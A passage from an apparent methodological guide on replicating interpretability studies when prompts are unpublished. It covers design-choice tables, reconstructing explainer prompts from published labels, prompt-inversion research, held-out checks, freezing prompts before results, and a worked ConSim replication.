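Thresholds are design choices and need separate rows, with the reason for each. Some of Hong's thresholds are easy to meet. One requires at least 5 of the 171 emotions to correlate with the preference scores at more than 0.3 in either direction. With 64 activities, about three would do so by chance. For Llama, 139 did, which is convincing, but just meeting the threshold would show little.

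The choice of subject model also needs a row. Hong's table lists it as the one intentional difference from the original. According to an appendix, Hong first screened several open-weight models on a smaller version of the same tests and kept Llama 3.1 8B because it did best. This screening is a sensible way to find a model worth studying, but it makes the pass count a poor guide to how other models would do.

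### Two treatments of the neutral texts

The neutral texts are the clearest case of the two replicators handling one gap differently. Their purpose is to find directions in activation space that have nothing to do with emotion, so that the researcher can remove them. If $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the main directions along which activations vary on the neutral texts, the cleaned vector for emotion $e$ is

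$$v'_e = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{m} (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k.$$

The original used just enough directions to account for 50% of the variation. Both replicators kept that threshold, but the directions come from the texts, so using different texts changes what the method removes.

The published prompt specifies conversations between a person and an AI assistant on the same 100 topics as the stories. The conversations should include programming, factual questions, office work, practical advice and neutral creative tasks, and some should begin with a system prompt. Neither speaker may show any feeling, even through polite phrases such as "Great question!". After generating the dialogues, the team changed the speaker labels from "Person" and "AI" to "Human" and "Assistant".

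Hollowell used this prompt unchanged, with the same writer as for the stories, to produce five dialogues per topic, or 500 in all. Hollowell then screened them for emotional content and made the same change to the labels. Only the number of dialogues and the screening were new.

Hong wrote 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues. The table correctly marks the number of transcripts as missing from the original paper, but omits that the paper describes their content and prints the prompt. A reader would conclude that Hong had to guess all of these details, when only the number was unknown. A later row, on removing unrelated variation, reads "Same". The procedure was the same, but Hong's purely factual answers probably vary less than the original set, which also contains code, instructions and lists of invented names. Hong's vectors may therefore retain some of the variation that the original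 removed.

Other replicators chose different values for the unknown number of neutral texts. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used 1,200 neutral dialogues, and Van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories. They print their story prompt word for word but not their prompt for the neutral stories, so anyone repeating their replication will have to write a replacement.

These differences may not matter much for the comparison with human ratings. When Hollowell calculated the correlations without removing anything, valence fell from 0.72 to 0.68 and arousal from 0.67 to 0.62. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that their qualitative findings hold for the uncleaned vectors. If leaving out the step changes so little, a moderately different set of neutral texts is unlikely to change much more. A very unsuitable set could still distort the results. If it contained emotional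 material, for example, the procedure could remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. Neither comparison covers the size of steering effects, where Hong's results differ most from the original.

### Filling in the table when the prompt is missing

When the prompt is unpublished, one row for "prompt" is too coarse. Anthropic's 2023 one-layer study, for example, describes its explainer prompt but doesn't quote it. The number of passages and how they were sampled would count as taken, the rough length of an answer as inferred, and the wording and worked examples as chosen. Each belongs in its own row, because a reader may trust the taken values but want to test the chosen ones.

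The table is most useful if the replicator starts it before running anything and never deletes entries. A changed value gets a new line with a date and a reason. Each entry should give the value itself or name a file that contains it, because a matching count doesn't guarantee matching contents. For anything taken or inferred from the paper, the entry should also quote the exact words and give their location, so that others can challenge the reading. The last column of the blank table below lists the results that a choice could affect. In Hong's case, it would have shown that most of the defaults could affect the steering experiment.

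| Design choice | Original wording and location | Value used | Taken, inferred or chosen | Date fixed, and whether results were known | Results it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model and version | | | | | |
| Source of the texts, or model that wrote them | | | | | |
| Stimulus prompt: wording | | | | | |
| Stimulus prompt: contents of each slot | | | | | |
| Explainer prompt: instructions | | | | | |
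| Explainer prompt: worked examples | | | | | |
| Scorer prompt | | | | | |
| Decoding settings for each call | | | | | |
| Layer, tokens and calculation | | | | | |
| Original result for comparison | | | | | |
| Criterion for agreement | | | | | |

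## Reconstructing a prompt from published outputs

If the search for the original prompt fails, the replicator has to write a substitute, and the best evidence about the missing prompt is usually the text it produced. A paper that omits its explainer prompt usually still shows some feature labels. The replicator can learn a lot from these labels about the form of the explainer's answers but much less about what it was asked, so the realistic goal is a small set of plausible prompts.

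### The procedure

The first step is to collect every published output, including those in appendices, figure captions and separate downloads. A complete set is much more useful than a handful of examples because it includes the failures. Paulo and colleagues, for example, released the labels for several complete SAEs. It also helps to note how the researchers chose each output. One figure in their paper shows eight labels drawn at random from the features active on four words of a sentence. Another shows labels that illustrate particular kinds of failure, so those are not a representative sample.

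The next step is to list what the outputs have in common. The eight random labels are good practice because the prompt behind them is public, so a replicator can check a guess against it. All eight name a part of speech, such as pronouns or adjectives, and six contain the word "often", as in "often used to convey a sense of capability". A replicator would reasonably write an instruction to name the part of speech and describe its typical use. But the pattern could also come from the worked examples in the prompt, or from how Llama 3.1 70b, the explainer, tends to write labels.

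The prompt bans lists of alternative interpretations, but a reader could not infer the ban from the same labels. One of them lists people, places, ideas, concepts, names, organisations, entities, presentations and resources. If an explainer follows an instruction badly, its outputs show almost no trace of that instruction.

The table lists the main things to look for. The last column matters because a replicator can easily mistake a quirk of the model or the layout for the result of an instruction.

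| What to record | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields, such as a label and a rating | The prompt asked for these fields | The authors' code added or dropped a field |
| Length | A word limit, or a request to be brief | The model's habits, or cuts to fit a table |
| Grammatical form | An instruction or a set of worked examples | The model's habits |
| Rating levels | The scale in the prompt | A longer scale with levels that the sample lacks |
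| Recurring phrases | Wording copied from the prompt | Stock phrases of the model |
| Treatment of unclear cases | A rule for such cases | The authors left unclear cases out |

The next step is to separate the instructions that affect only the format from those that change the task. "Use at most ten words" is mostly about format. Giving the explainer activation strengths, or passages on which the feature is inactive, changes what it is describing. The explainer in Anthropic's one-layer study was given contrasting passages and the one used by Paulo and colleagues was not, yet both wrote short descriptive phrases, and a reader could not reliably tell from a phrase which design produced it.

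Paulo and colleagues compared several of these choices on more than 500 features. As with the "buffer" feature, showing only the strongest passages tended to produce narrower labels, which were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones. Showing more passages helped slightly. Moderate changes to passage length made little difference, and asking the explainer to reason step by step did not significantly improve the labels. A missing description of how passages were selected therefore deserves attention before the other gaps, although the order might change with another explainer.

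The last step is to write several candidate prompts that differ on each undecided point. With $k$ undecided yes-or-no choices there are $2^k$ combinations, so five choices would require 32 prompts. Changing one choice at a time from a base prompt requires only $k + 1$ prompts, or six in this case, but it can miss choices that matter only in combination. It also helps to set aside some of the published outputs before writing any prompts, so that they can be used later for testing.

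### Why outputs do not determine the prompt

A published output is $y = f(M, p, x)$, where $M$ is the model that wrote it, $p$ the prompt template and $x$ the material in the slots, such as the passages for one feature. The replicator knows $y$ and wants $p$. Even with $M$ and $x$ in hand, there is usually a whole set of prompts that fit:

$$\mathcal{P}_y = \{\, p : d\big(f(M, p, x),\, y\big) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

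Here $d$ measures how different two outputs are, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. This adapts a definition from *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on working out prompts from responses. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can rarely be zero, because it has to be at least as large as the usual difference between two runs of the original prompt. At that tolerance, other prompts also count as matches.

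For one response about competitors' prices, Suhail and colleagues' method proposed seven prompts. One was identical to the original, which asked how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies. Another asked about the strengths and weaknesses of those strategies. Someone replicating the work without the original prompt would have no obvious way to pick the right one.

Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose that two candidate prompts, $p_1$ and $p_2$, differ only in what the explainer should do when it finds no clear pattern, and that the authors published only clear labels. By Bayes' rule,

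$$\frac{P(p_1 \mid y)}{P(p_2 \mid y)} = \frac{P(y \mid p_1)}{P(y \mid p_2)} \cdot \frac{P(p_1)}{P(p_2)}.$$

The published labels are equally likely under both prompts, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The replicator is therefore as uncertain as before about which prompt was used, no matter how many clear labels the paper prints. The two prompts could still give quite different average scores, because unclear features may make up a large share of the total.

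Using a different explainer model can also hide differences between the original prompt and the reconstructed one. Suppose the original explainer wrote short labels without being told to, but the replicator's explainer tends to write full paragraphs. If the replicator adds "use at most ten words", the labels may match in length even though the original prompt had no such instruction. Replicators can avoid this by using the original explainer, if the paper names the exact version and the provider still offers it.

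The passages given to the explainer are often unknown too. A replicator with the same SAE and text collection can find passages on which a feature is active, but they may not be the same ones. A label may look too narrow because the prompt included an instruction to be specific or because the passages were unrepresentative.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a much easier version of this problem. Ten language models were given a response and a list containing the prompt that produced it and several paraphrases, then asked to pick the original prompt. Their accuracy ranged from 36% to 61%. The main text describes five options but the printed question has three, so guessing would give either 20% or 33%, and the lowest result may be barely better than chance. The test included only cases where the different wordings led to clearly different responses, which should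 have made the task easier. Today's strongest models might do better than these ten, but someone replicating a method doesn't have a list that is sure to include the original prompt.

### An invented example

Suppose a paper on SAE features publishes eight labels, each with a confidence rating, but omits its explainer prompt.

| Label | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Legal citations, especially section numbers in statutes | High |
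| Apologies in customer-service emails | High |
| The word "bank" in the sense of a riverbank | Medium |
| Closing brackets in Python function calls | High |
| Expressions of doubt before a factual claim | Medium |
| Names of Scandinavian cities | High |
| Nineteenth-century dates, especially in biographies | High |
| Unclear; possibly words related to water | Low |

The format is fairly easy to work out. Apart from the opening "Unclear; possibly" in the last row, every label is a noun phrase, and none is longer than nine words or ends in a full stop. The rating has at least three levels. Two labels use "especially" to add a typical case. "Unclear; possibly" looks like fixed wording for doubtful features, although a single instance could be the model's own phrase. A replicator might write:

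> Reply with one noun phrase of at most ten words, without a full stop, and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. If one case is typical, add it after the word "especially". If you find no clear pattern, begin with "Unclear; possibly".

All three candidates below end with this paragraph. They differ in their passages, their question and what the rating means.

| Candidate | Passages in the prompt | Question | "High" means |
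|---|---|---|---|
| Common theme | The 20 with the strongest activations, with active tokens marked | What do the marked tokens have in common? | Nearly every passage fits the label |
| Graded | 20 from the whole activation range, with the strengths listed | What best predicts how strongly the feature is active? | The label predicts the strengths well |
| Contrast | Ten active and ten inactive, in separate groups | What sets the active passages apart? | No inactive passage fits the label |

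Suppose the "bank" feature is strongly active on riverbanks, weakly active on "shore" and "coast", and inactive on banks that lend money. The common-theme prompt would include only riverbanks, and the explainer might write "The word 'bank'" and might or might not specify the sense. The graded prompt would also include shores and coasts, so "Land beside water, especially riverbanks" would be a natural answer. The contrast prompt's inactive passages might happen to include financial banks, which would give the explainer a reason to specify the sense.

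The published label specifies the sense, which slightly favours the contrast prompt, but an explainer given only passages about riverbanks could easily have produced the same label. The other seven labels fit all three candidate prompts. A label containing "but not" would be stronger evidence for the contrast prompt, and one such as "most strongly before a verb" would suggest that the explainer was given activation strengths. A sentence in the methods section on how the authors chose the passages would be better evidence than either kind of label.

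The replicator should keep all three prompts. The comparison by Paulo and colleagues gives a reason to expect narrower labels from the common-theme prompt than from the graded one, and the two sets of labels could score differently on the same test. The ratings are not comparable either, because the same label could be rated "high" under the common-theme prompt for fitting every active passage and "low" under the contrast prompt for also fitting half the inactive ones.

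### What research on inferring prompts has found

Computer scientists have studied the general problem of working out a prompt from a model's outputs, which they call *language model inversion*. The studies below measure how much information about a prompt remains in the outputs, though none of them concerns interpretability.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2023) trained a small language model to guess the prompts given to Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model. Its main method used the probability that Llama assigned to every possible next token. A second version, trained for comparison, used only one text output. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) also worked from text but used 64 outputs for each prompt.

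Both teams measured success in several ways. *Exact match* is the percentage of prompts that the method recovered word for word. *BLEU* measures overlap in short sequences of words, from 0 to 100. *Cosine similarity* compares meaning. A separate model converts the two prompts into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the score is

$$100 \times \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The table gives results for the chat version of Llama-2 7B.

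| Study | Evidence about each prompt | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | 93.6 | 58.3 | 23.4% |
| Morris and colleagues | One text output | 90.2 | 25.6 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text outputs | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text outputs, prompts from a new source | 84.2 | 2.5 | Close to 0% |

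With one text output, the method often came close to the meaning but never recovered the exact wording. With 64 outputs, it recovered about a fifth of the prompts exactly, but only when the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. It recovered almost none of the wording of prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online (last row).

The cosine scores overstate how well the prompts were recovered, because poor guesses also score highly. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-4 guess the prompts from Llama's most probable next tokens, the guesses had a BLEU score of only 6 but a cosine similarity of 79. Compared with that, a cosine similarity of 84 is modest. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. It answered yes for 83% of the familiar kind of prompt and 44% of the new kind.

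A reconstruction can also keep most of a prompt's words but change the question. One prompt in Morris and colleagues asked what impact workplace policies have on reducing unconscious bias. The reconstruction asked about the impact of unconscious biases on workplace policies, which swaps cause and effect. The method that produced it had access to probabilities, and so had more information than a reader of a paper has.

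More outputs help only up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues went from 64 outputs per prompt to 256, BLEU rose from 56.8 to 57.7 and cosine similarity fell slightly. They also warn that their method may not exactly recover worked examples inside a prompt. This seriously limits its use for explainer prompts, which often rely on such examples.

A prompt's exact wording is harder to recover without knowing which model produced the outputs. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained their method on Llama's outputs and then applied it to outputs from GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. Exact matches fell from 21% to between 6% and 9%, but cosine similarity stayed above 92, so the general meaning carried over between models much better than the wording did.

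*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method closer to what a replicator would do by hand. A language model proposes prompts, and a search procedure improves them step by step. The method needs no training and can work from as few as five outputs. On average, its cosine similarity was 8.55% higher than that of Zhang and colleagues' method. According to the paper, it does less well when outputs are minimal or uninformative, which is true of many feature labels.

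Suhail and colleagues later ran this method on 100 prompts given to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The new prompts produced responses close to the original ones, with a cosine similarity of 89, but were themselves poor matches for the original prompts, scoring only 65. This result needs some caution because Suhail and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and the scores varied widely.

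Their own method trains a model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. Given one response, the model continues backwards into the prompt. On the same 100 prompts it scored 64.8 for exact match, against 25.4 for the best version of Zhang and colleagues' method. "Exact match" here probably means something looser than recovering the whole prompt, such as the share of tokens in the right place. A perfectly recovered prompt scores 100 on token F1, a measure of shared tokens, so if 64.8% of the prompts had been recovered perfectly, the average F1 would be at least 64.8. The reported average is 63.6.

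The method clearly recovers more wording than earlier ones when it has been trained on the model that produced the responses. When the responses came from Llama-2 7B instead of Qwen, the exact score dropped to 17, though cosine similarity was still 84. In one example, the original prompt asked for a simple trading strategy "with code", but the reconstruction asked how to exploit the same market effect in trading and didn't mention code. In an interpretability pipeline, losing a requirement like that could change the task.

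*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) tests whether a trained decoder can recover the instruction that gave a text its style. The decoder's answers matched the true instructions better than the descriptions a language model gave when asked to describe the style, as measured by shared words, similarity in meaning and another language model's judgement. A replicator who gives a chatbot published labels and asks what style instruction produced them is using the weaker approach.

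A prompt's wording is easier to recover when more of the model's internal calculation is available. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) used next-token probabilities from several steps of generation instead of one. They recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods did, and in one case the rate rose from 17% to 60%. Interpretability papers almost never publish such probabilities for their explainers. If a prompt is confidential, releasing these probabilities might reveal it anyway.

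In most respects, a replicator's task is harder than the one in these experiments. The test prompts were generally short, single requests (about 25 to 30 tokens in Suhail and colleagues' experiments), and the responses often repeated much of their content. An explainer prompt may have pages of instructions and examples, and its output may be six words about something else. But the replicator has the advantage that published labels come from one template used with many different sets of passages, so whatever stays constant across the labels is more likely to come from the template or the model than from the passages.

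### Automated recovery of unstated details

Papers leave out more than prompts. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperRepro, an AI system that reads a machine-learning paper and writes code to reproduce it, filling in details the paper doesn't state. It starts from the code of related papers that the target paper cites, since authors often omit what they borrowed. It then runs its code and revises it in response to errors and results. It also draws on common practices it collected by reproducing a separate set of training papers.

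The team tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers covering ten tasks in recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. If $P_i$ is a result from the official code and $\hat{P}_i$ the matching result from the generated code, the gap between them is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|P_i - \hat{P}_i|}{\max(P_i, \hat{P}_i)} \times 100\%.$$

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for the best competing system. The gap ranged from 3.3% for long-term forecasting to 25.4% for detecting anomalies in time series. Experts who read the code gave PaperRepro an average of 8.49 out of 10 for faithfulness and completeness, compared with 6.23 for the best competitor.

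The study is only indirectly relevant to prompts. It recovered details such as data preparation, training schedules and the reuse of earlier code, but did not test whether the system could reconstruct an unpublished prompt. It defines unstated knowledge as decisions that a paper alone does not settle but that become clear from related code, trial runs and common practice. This definition leaves out some of what a replicator needs, since the exact wording of a lost prompt may never become clear from any of these sources.

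Borrowing from related papers does carry over to prompts. In recommendation and time series, more than 70% of the code in PaperRepro's first drafts came from cited papers, either unchanged or adapted. Researchers also reuse prompts from earlier papers, as Templeton and colleagues did with the labelling pipeline. So it is better to adapt a published prompt from the same group, or from a paper whose method the authors say they followed, than to write a candidate from scratch.

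The run-and-revise step is harder to copy. It contributed the most to PaperRepro's results, and removing it raised the gap from about 10% to about 50% in the two fields where the team tried this. But the step has access to the reference results and revises the generated code until it comes close to them or the attempts run out, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. Ordinary code also gives signs of error that don't depend on knowing the answer, such as crashes and failed training runs. A badly reconstructed prompt usually runs without errors and returns a plausible label, so revision is guided mainly by the distance from the published result, which is what the replication is supposed to test.

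## Checking the reconstruction without fitting it to the result

Running several plausible prompts and keeping whichever comes closest to the paper's main result spoils the replication. If the replicator picked a prompt because it gave a score of 0.74, that score can't also be evidence that the original finding holds. It is safer to divide up the published material before running anything, using some outputs to draft the prompt and others to check it, and keeping the main result out of both steps.

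### Dividing the published outputs

Suppose a paper prints 40 feature labels. The replicator could draft the prompt from 20 chosen at random, hold out the other 20, and record the random seed. If the labels come from several figures, each half should include some from every figure, because the authors may have chosen each figure's labels differently. Labels for closely related features should go in the same half. Otherwise, a held-out label may be almost a copy of one used for drafting.

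Small held-out sets give rough answers. If a share $p$ of $m$ held-out labels match, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

With 16 matches out of 20, the 95% interval for the match rate is roughly 62% to 98%, which is narrow enough to reject a badly wrong prompt but too wide to choose between two good ones.

The replicator has usually read the whole paper already. One solution is to give the drafting half to a colleague who hasn't read the paper. Another is to hold out material that nobody on the team has opened, such as a downloadable file of labels.

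A language model that helps with the drafting may also have seen the paper or its code during training. Monks, Harper and Heather (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research*, faced this risk when they used the chatbot Perplexity to rebuild two published simulations of hospital care. They chose simulations whose code, written in VBA and the commercial package Simul8, had apparently never been online, and they had the chatbot write new versions in Python. The chatbot was therefore unlikely to be repeating code from memory.

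### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance for scores has to allow for the difference between two runs of the same prompt. If scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between the replicator's score and a single published score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With a tolerance below about $2\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 2.8s$, the replicator would reject the correct prompt more than 5% of the time.

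The tolerance also has to be tight enough for a wrong prompt to fail. The replicator can test this by running a deliberately altered version of the candidate prompt. For example, if the candidate shows the explainer both active and inactive passages, the altered version could show only active ones. If both prompts pass, the replicator can't use the check to distinguish between them.

In the hospital study, for example, Monks and colleagues set the tolerance in advance. One modeller wrote prompts from the published descriptions of a critical care unit and a stroke service. A second modeller repeated the work with the same sequence of prompts but could edit them or add new ones. Success meant that the two modellers' versions gave the same results to within 5%, a tolerance in line with earlier replication studies. For both simulations, the two versions agreed to two decimal places, partly because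 they were designed to use the same random seeds. The second modeller needed more prompts, 36 instead of 26 for critical care and 57 instead of 41 for stroke.

The 5% applied only to agreement between the two reconstructions. When the team compared the reconstructions with the original papers, the stroke simulation reproduced the published results in the experiments they ran, but the critical care simulation had too many arrivals and occupied beds. The original paper did not give the distribution of arrivals for planned surgery, and both versions used the same substitute. Two people who reconstruct a prompt from the same paper could likewise agree because they made the same wrong guess.

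The second modeller had also seen the first's prompts and code, so the two versions were far from independent. Monks was the lead author of the 2016 stroke paper as well, which may have made that simulation easier to rebuild.

The procedure's use of tests carries over well to prompts. The team ran 28 tests on the critical care simulation and 34 on the stroke simulation, including extreme cases such as a length of stay of zero. These tests can expose errors without reference to the published results. A replicator could test a prompt in a similar way by giving the explainer passages for a made-up feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday". If the resulting label isn't about Tuesday, the prompt is faulty, and this check doesn't use any of the held-out outputs.

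### Comparing format, content and scores

A reconstructed prompt can match the original in one respect and fail in another, so each comparison needs its own tolerance.

Format is the easiest to check, because a short program can count words and look for the right fields. It is also the weakest test, because the replicator wrote the prompt to produce this format. All three candidates in the previous section's invented example would pass.

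To compare content, a grader should judge whether the original and new labels for the same feature mean the same thing, seeing them in random order and without knowing which is which. The result should be compared with how often two runs of the reconstructed prompt agree with each other and how often labels for unrelated features appear to agree. For example, a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two labels match if labels for unrelated features reach 0.75.

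Scores need to be compared item by item as well as on average. If one feature scored 0.9 in the original and 0.6 in the replication, and another did the reverse, the average would be unchanged. This step is necessary even when the content of the descriptions matches, because descriptions can stay very similar while their scores vary substantially, as van der Ben and colleagues found in their study of SAE scores.

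Some papers publish only a headline average score. The replicator can then use only format and content to check the prompt, and has to leave the score comparison until the final run.

### Freezing the prompt

Once a prompt has passed these checks, the replicator should save its full text with a public date stamp, for example in a repository or a preregistration. The record should include the model version, the decoding settings and the code that turns replies into scores. The replicator should compute the headline result only after saving this record.

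Bugs may still turn up afterwards. A reasonable rule is to fix only what would have needed fixing even if the result had matched, and to report the numbers from before and after the fix. People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them. Both of Hong's code corrections, for example, followed a failed check. The corrections were sensible, but a similar error in a check that had passed might have gone unnoticed.

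The cost of skipping the freeze is easy to work out. If a wrong prompt has a probability $q$ of matching the headline number by luck, and the replicator tries $n$ prompts, the chance of at least one lucky match is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1$, a replicator who tries 20 prompts has an 88% chance of at least one match even if the original finding is unsound. Suppose each prompt has an 80% chance of matching if the finding is sound. A match from one frozen prompt is then eight times as likely if the finding is sound as if it isn't. If the replicator can try up to 20 prompts and stop at the first match, a match is almost certain if the finding is sound and 88% likely if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.14. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent. Real variants of a prompt resemble each other, so repeated attempts would weaken the evidence less than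 this, but each one would still weaken it further.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freedom such choices give social scientists who use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. By choosing among these models and wordings, a researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, hide 98.1% of the true effects, and make 68.3% of them appear significant in the wrong direction.

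These figures show what someone could find by searching over both models and prompts, which is more than most people would find by accident. In a separate analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions, prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. A replicator who keeps the original explainer and changes only the prompt therefore probably has a lower risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. Still, Baumann and colleagues found that manipulated and honest analyses are almost impossible to tell apart afterwards. They recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried.

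Ignoring the headline result could leave the replicator with a worse prompt, because that result may be the most informative number in the paper. If the aim is to get a working copy of the method to use on a new model, it makes sense to fit the prompt to the headline result. But the replicator can't then report the match as a successful replication, and needs a different result for the test. If a paper reports scores for two SAEs, for example, the replicator could tune the prompt on the first and test it on the second. Hollowell's rule against tuning inherited choices avoids this problem.

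### The ConSim replication

A replication from September 2026 shows what these checks can detect. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to test explanations of text classifiers. One of its classifiers guesses a person's profession from a short biography. An explanation consists of *concepts*, which are directions in the classifier's activations. Each concept is presented as a few words, such as "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth".

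The scorer, which the ConSim papers call a simulator, is a language model that reads the explanation and usually 20 examples of the classifier's decisions. It then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. If $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output on text $i$ and $\Psi(x_i)$ is the scorer's prediction, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\Psi(x_i) = f(x_i)\},$$

the share of texts on which the two agree. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a scorer that always named the correct profession would get about 0.5.

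The main result is a ranking of methods for finding concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) came first, sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA) tied for second, and PCA and singular value decomposition (SVD) came last, below a baseline with no explanation. The original team chose the number of concepts for each method on two sets of 40 texts and reported results on five other sets.

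In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) kept the logic of the test, the types of prompt, three of the four datasets, and the balance between the classifier's right and wrong answers. But they used different classifiers and replaced the original main scorer, GPT-4o-mini, with Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The new classifiers can have negative activations, which NMF can't handle, so they used a variant called Semi-NMF instead. They also raised the number of random seeds to 50 and averaged them in groups of five, so each score used 100 predictions instead of 20.

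The replicators wrote three versions of the prompt. The first, *old_consim*, reconstructs the original format. The second, *new_consim*, rearranges the same information. The third, *simulator_consim*, also tells the scorer that it is imitating another classifier.

| | old_consim | new_consim | simulator_consim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assign a class to each text | Assign a class to the text | Reproduce another classifier's answer, even when disagreeing with it |
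| Examples | All texts, then all explanations, then all classes | Text, class and explanation together for each example | As in new_consim, but with the class labelled as the model's prediction |
| Importance of a concept | Symbols from −− to ++ | Phrases such as "Highly supportive" | As in new_consim |
| New texts | 20 in one request | One per request | One per request |

With old_consim, sparse autoencoders came first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF, and PCA and SVD were again at the bottom. The replicators did not expect the same numbers, since so much else had changed, and judged success by whether the broad order stayed the same. They gave no numerical tolerance. The agreement is unlikely to be luck, because a random ordering of the seven entries would put the same three on top and the same two at the bottom only 1 time in 210.

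The verdict depends on the criterion, though. The replication passes if the criterion is "the same three methods on top" but fails if it is "the same winner", because NMF won the original comparison. That failure is less serious than it sounds, because NMF could not run on three of the five original classifiers, and on those three, sparse autoencoders and ICA took the top two places, much as they did in the replication. A replicator who had fixed the criterion in advance could have named those three classifiers as the right comparison, and readers would not have to wonder whether someone chose it after seeing the results.

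### What the three formats reveal

The replicators then compared new_consim with old_consim on the same texts and classifiers. There were ten types of prompt, which differed in whether they included explanations and examples and whether they hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1". The new format scored significantly higher on eight of the ten. It scored lower on the type with explanations but no examples, and there was no significant difference on the type with neither. (Both exceptions showed the real class names.)

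The two formats still ranked the configurations similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. A constant shift doesn't affect a correlation, so two prompts can correlate perfectly even if one always scores ten points higher. This is a good reason to set separate tolerances for the order of the methods and the level of the scores.

The shift also varied. When Poché and colleagues split the comparison by dataset and prompt type, 33 of the 60 differences were significant, with 26 favouring the new format and seven the old. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, none favoured the new format. Two replicators who checked the same prompt on different datasets could easily reach different conclusions.

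One of the eight improvements is odd because it came from the prompt type that hid the class names and gave neither examples nor explanations. The scorer had no information about what "Class_1" meant, so it should have been at chance in both formats, and the new format can't have improved its understanding of the task. The two formats also number the hidden classes differently, which might have changed how the scorer guessed. A paper's description of its prompt is unlikely to include details this small, yet they could produce a significant difference in scores.

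Telling the scorer explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores. The ConSim paper describes the scorer's job as predicting what the classifier would have predicted, but the prompt in its appendix begins "You are a classifier" and asks for the class of each text, without mentioning imitation. A careful reader who worked only from the description would probably have included an instruction to imitate, as in simulator_consim, and obtained lower scores.

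The ranking of methods would have been a poor way to catch a wrong prompt. Under new_consim, a deliberately different format, sparse autoencoders again came first, though Semi-NMF and ICA swapped places. Individual predictions are not a much better check when the prompt shows the real class names. In those experiments, any two prompt types led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time on average, even when one had no examples or explanations. The scorers' predictions seem to have depended mostly on prior knowledge of the classification task. A reconstruction that left out the explanations entirely could therefore have matched most of the original predictions.

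The 5% tolerance from the hospital study would also be too loose for this method, because the effects are small. For three of the four scorers in the replication, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68, and concept-based explanations generally added one to three percentage points. Five per cent of 0.66 is 3.3 percentage points, so a replication could lose the whole benefit of the explanations and still pass.

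### How far this was from a blind reconstruction

The replicators didn't have to guess the prompt for old_consim, though they call it a reconstruction. Antonin Poché is the first author of both ConSim papers, and Fanny Jourdan is a co-author of both. The original paper included a complete example prompt and linked to its code. Both researchers also worked on a software library for explaining language models. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents this library and lists ConSim among its metrics. The replicators disclose that the library already contained an implementation of old_consim and that their plots rely on the original code.

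Outsiders can see the prompts too, because Interpreto's *ConSim* function returns the finished prompts if the user doesn't connect a language model, according to its documentation. The documentation and the paper seem to differ on the 0.05 threshold that decides which concepts to show. In the documentation it is a limit on cumulative importance, whereas in the paper it applies to each concept separately. The printed prompt supports the paper's version. It lists three concepts for "professor", each marked with a symbol for an importance of at least 0.05, so the first alone would have reached a cumulative limit.

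The replication is therefore good evidence that ConSim's ranking holds when the classifiers, scorer and prompt layout change, but almost no evidence about whether an outsider could have recovered the prompt from the published results. Because the original prompt is public, ConSim would be a good subject for a blind trial. Someone who had not seen the appendix or the code could write a prompt from the main text, freeze it, run it, and only then compare it with the original.

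## Measuring how far the results depend on the unknown prompt

A frozen prompt produces one result, but other prompts would have fitted the published outputs just as well. A replicator can measure how much the choice matters by running the pipeline under several plausible prompts and reporting how much the results vary. If every prompt leads to the same conclusion, the missing wording probably doesn't matter much for that conclusion. If the conclusions differ, the replicator can't settle the question with a single run, even one that closely matches the paper.

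### Running the sensitivity test

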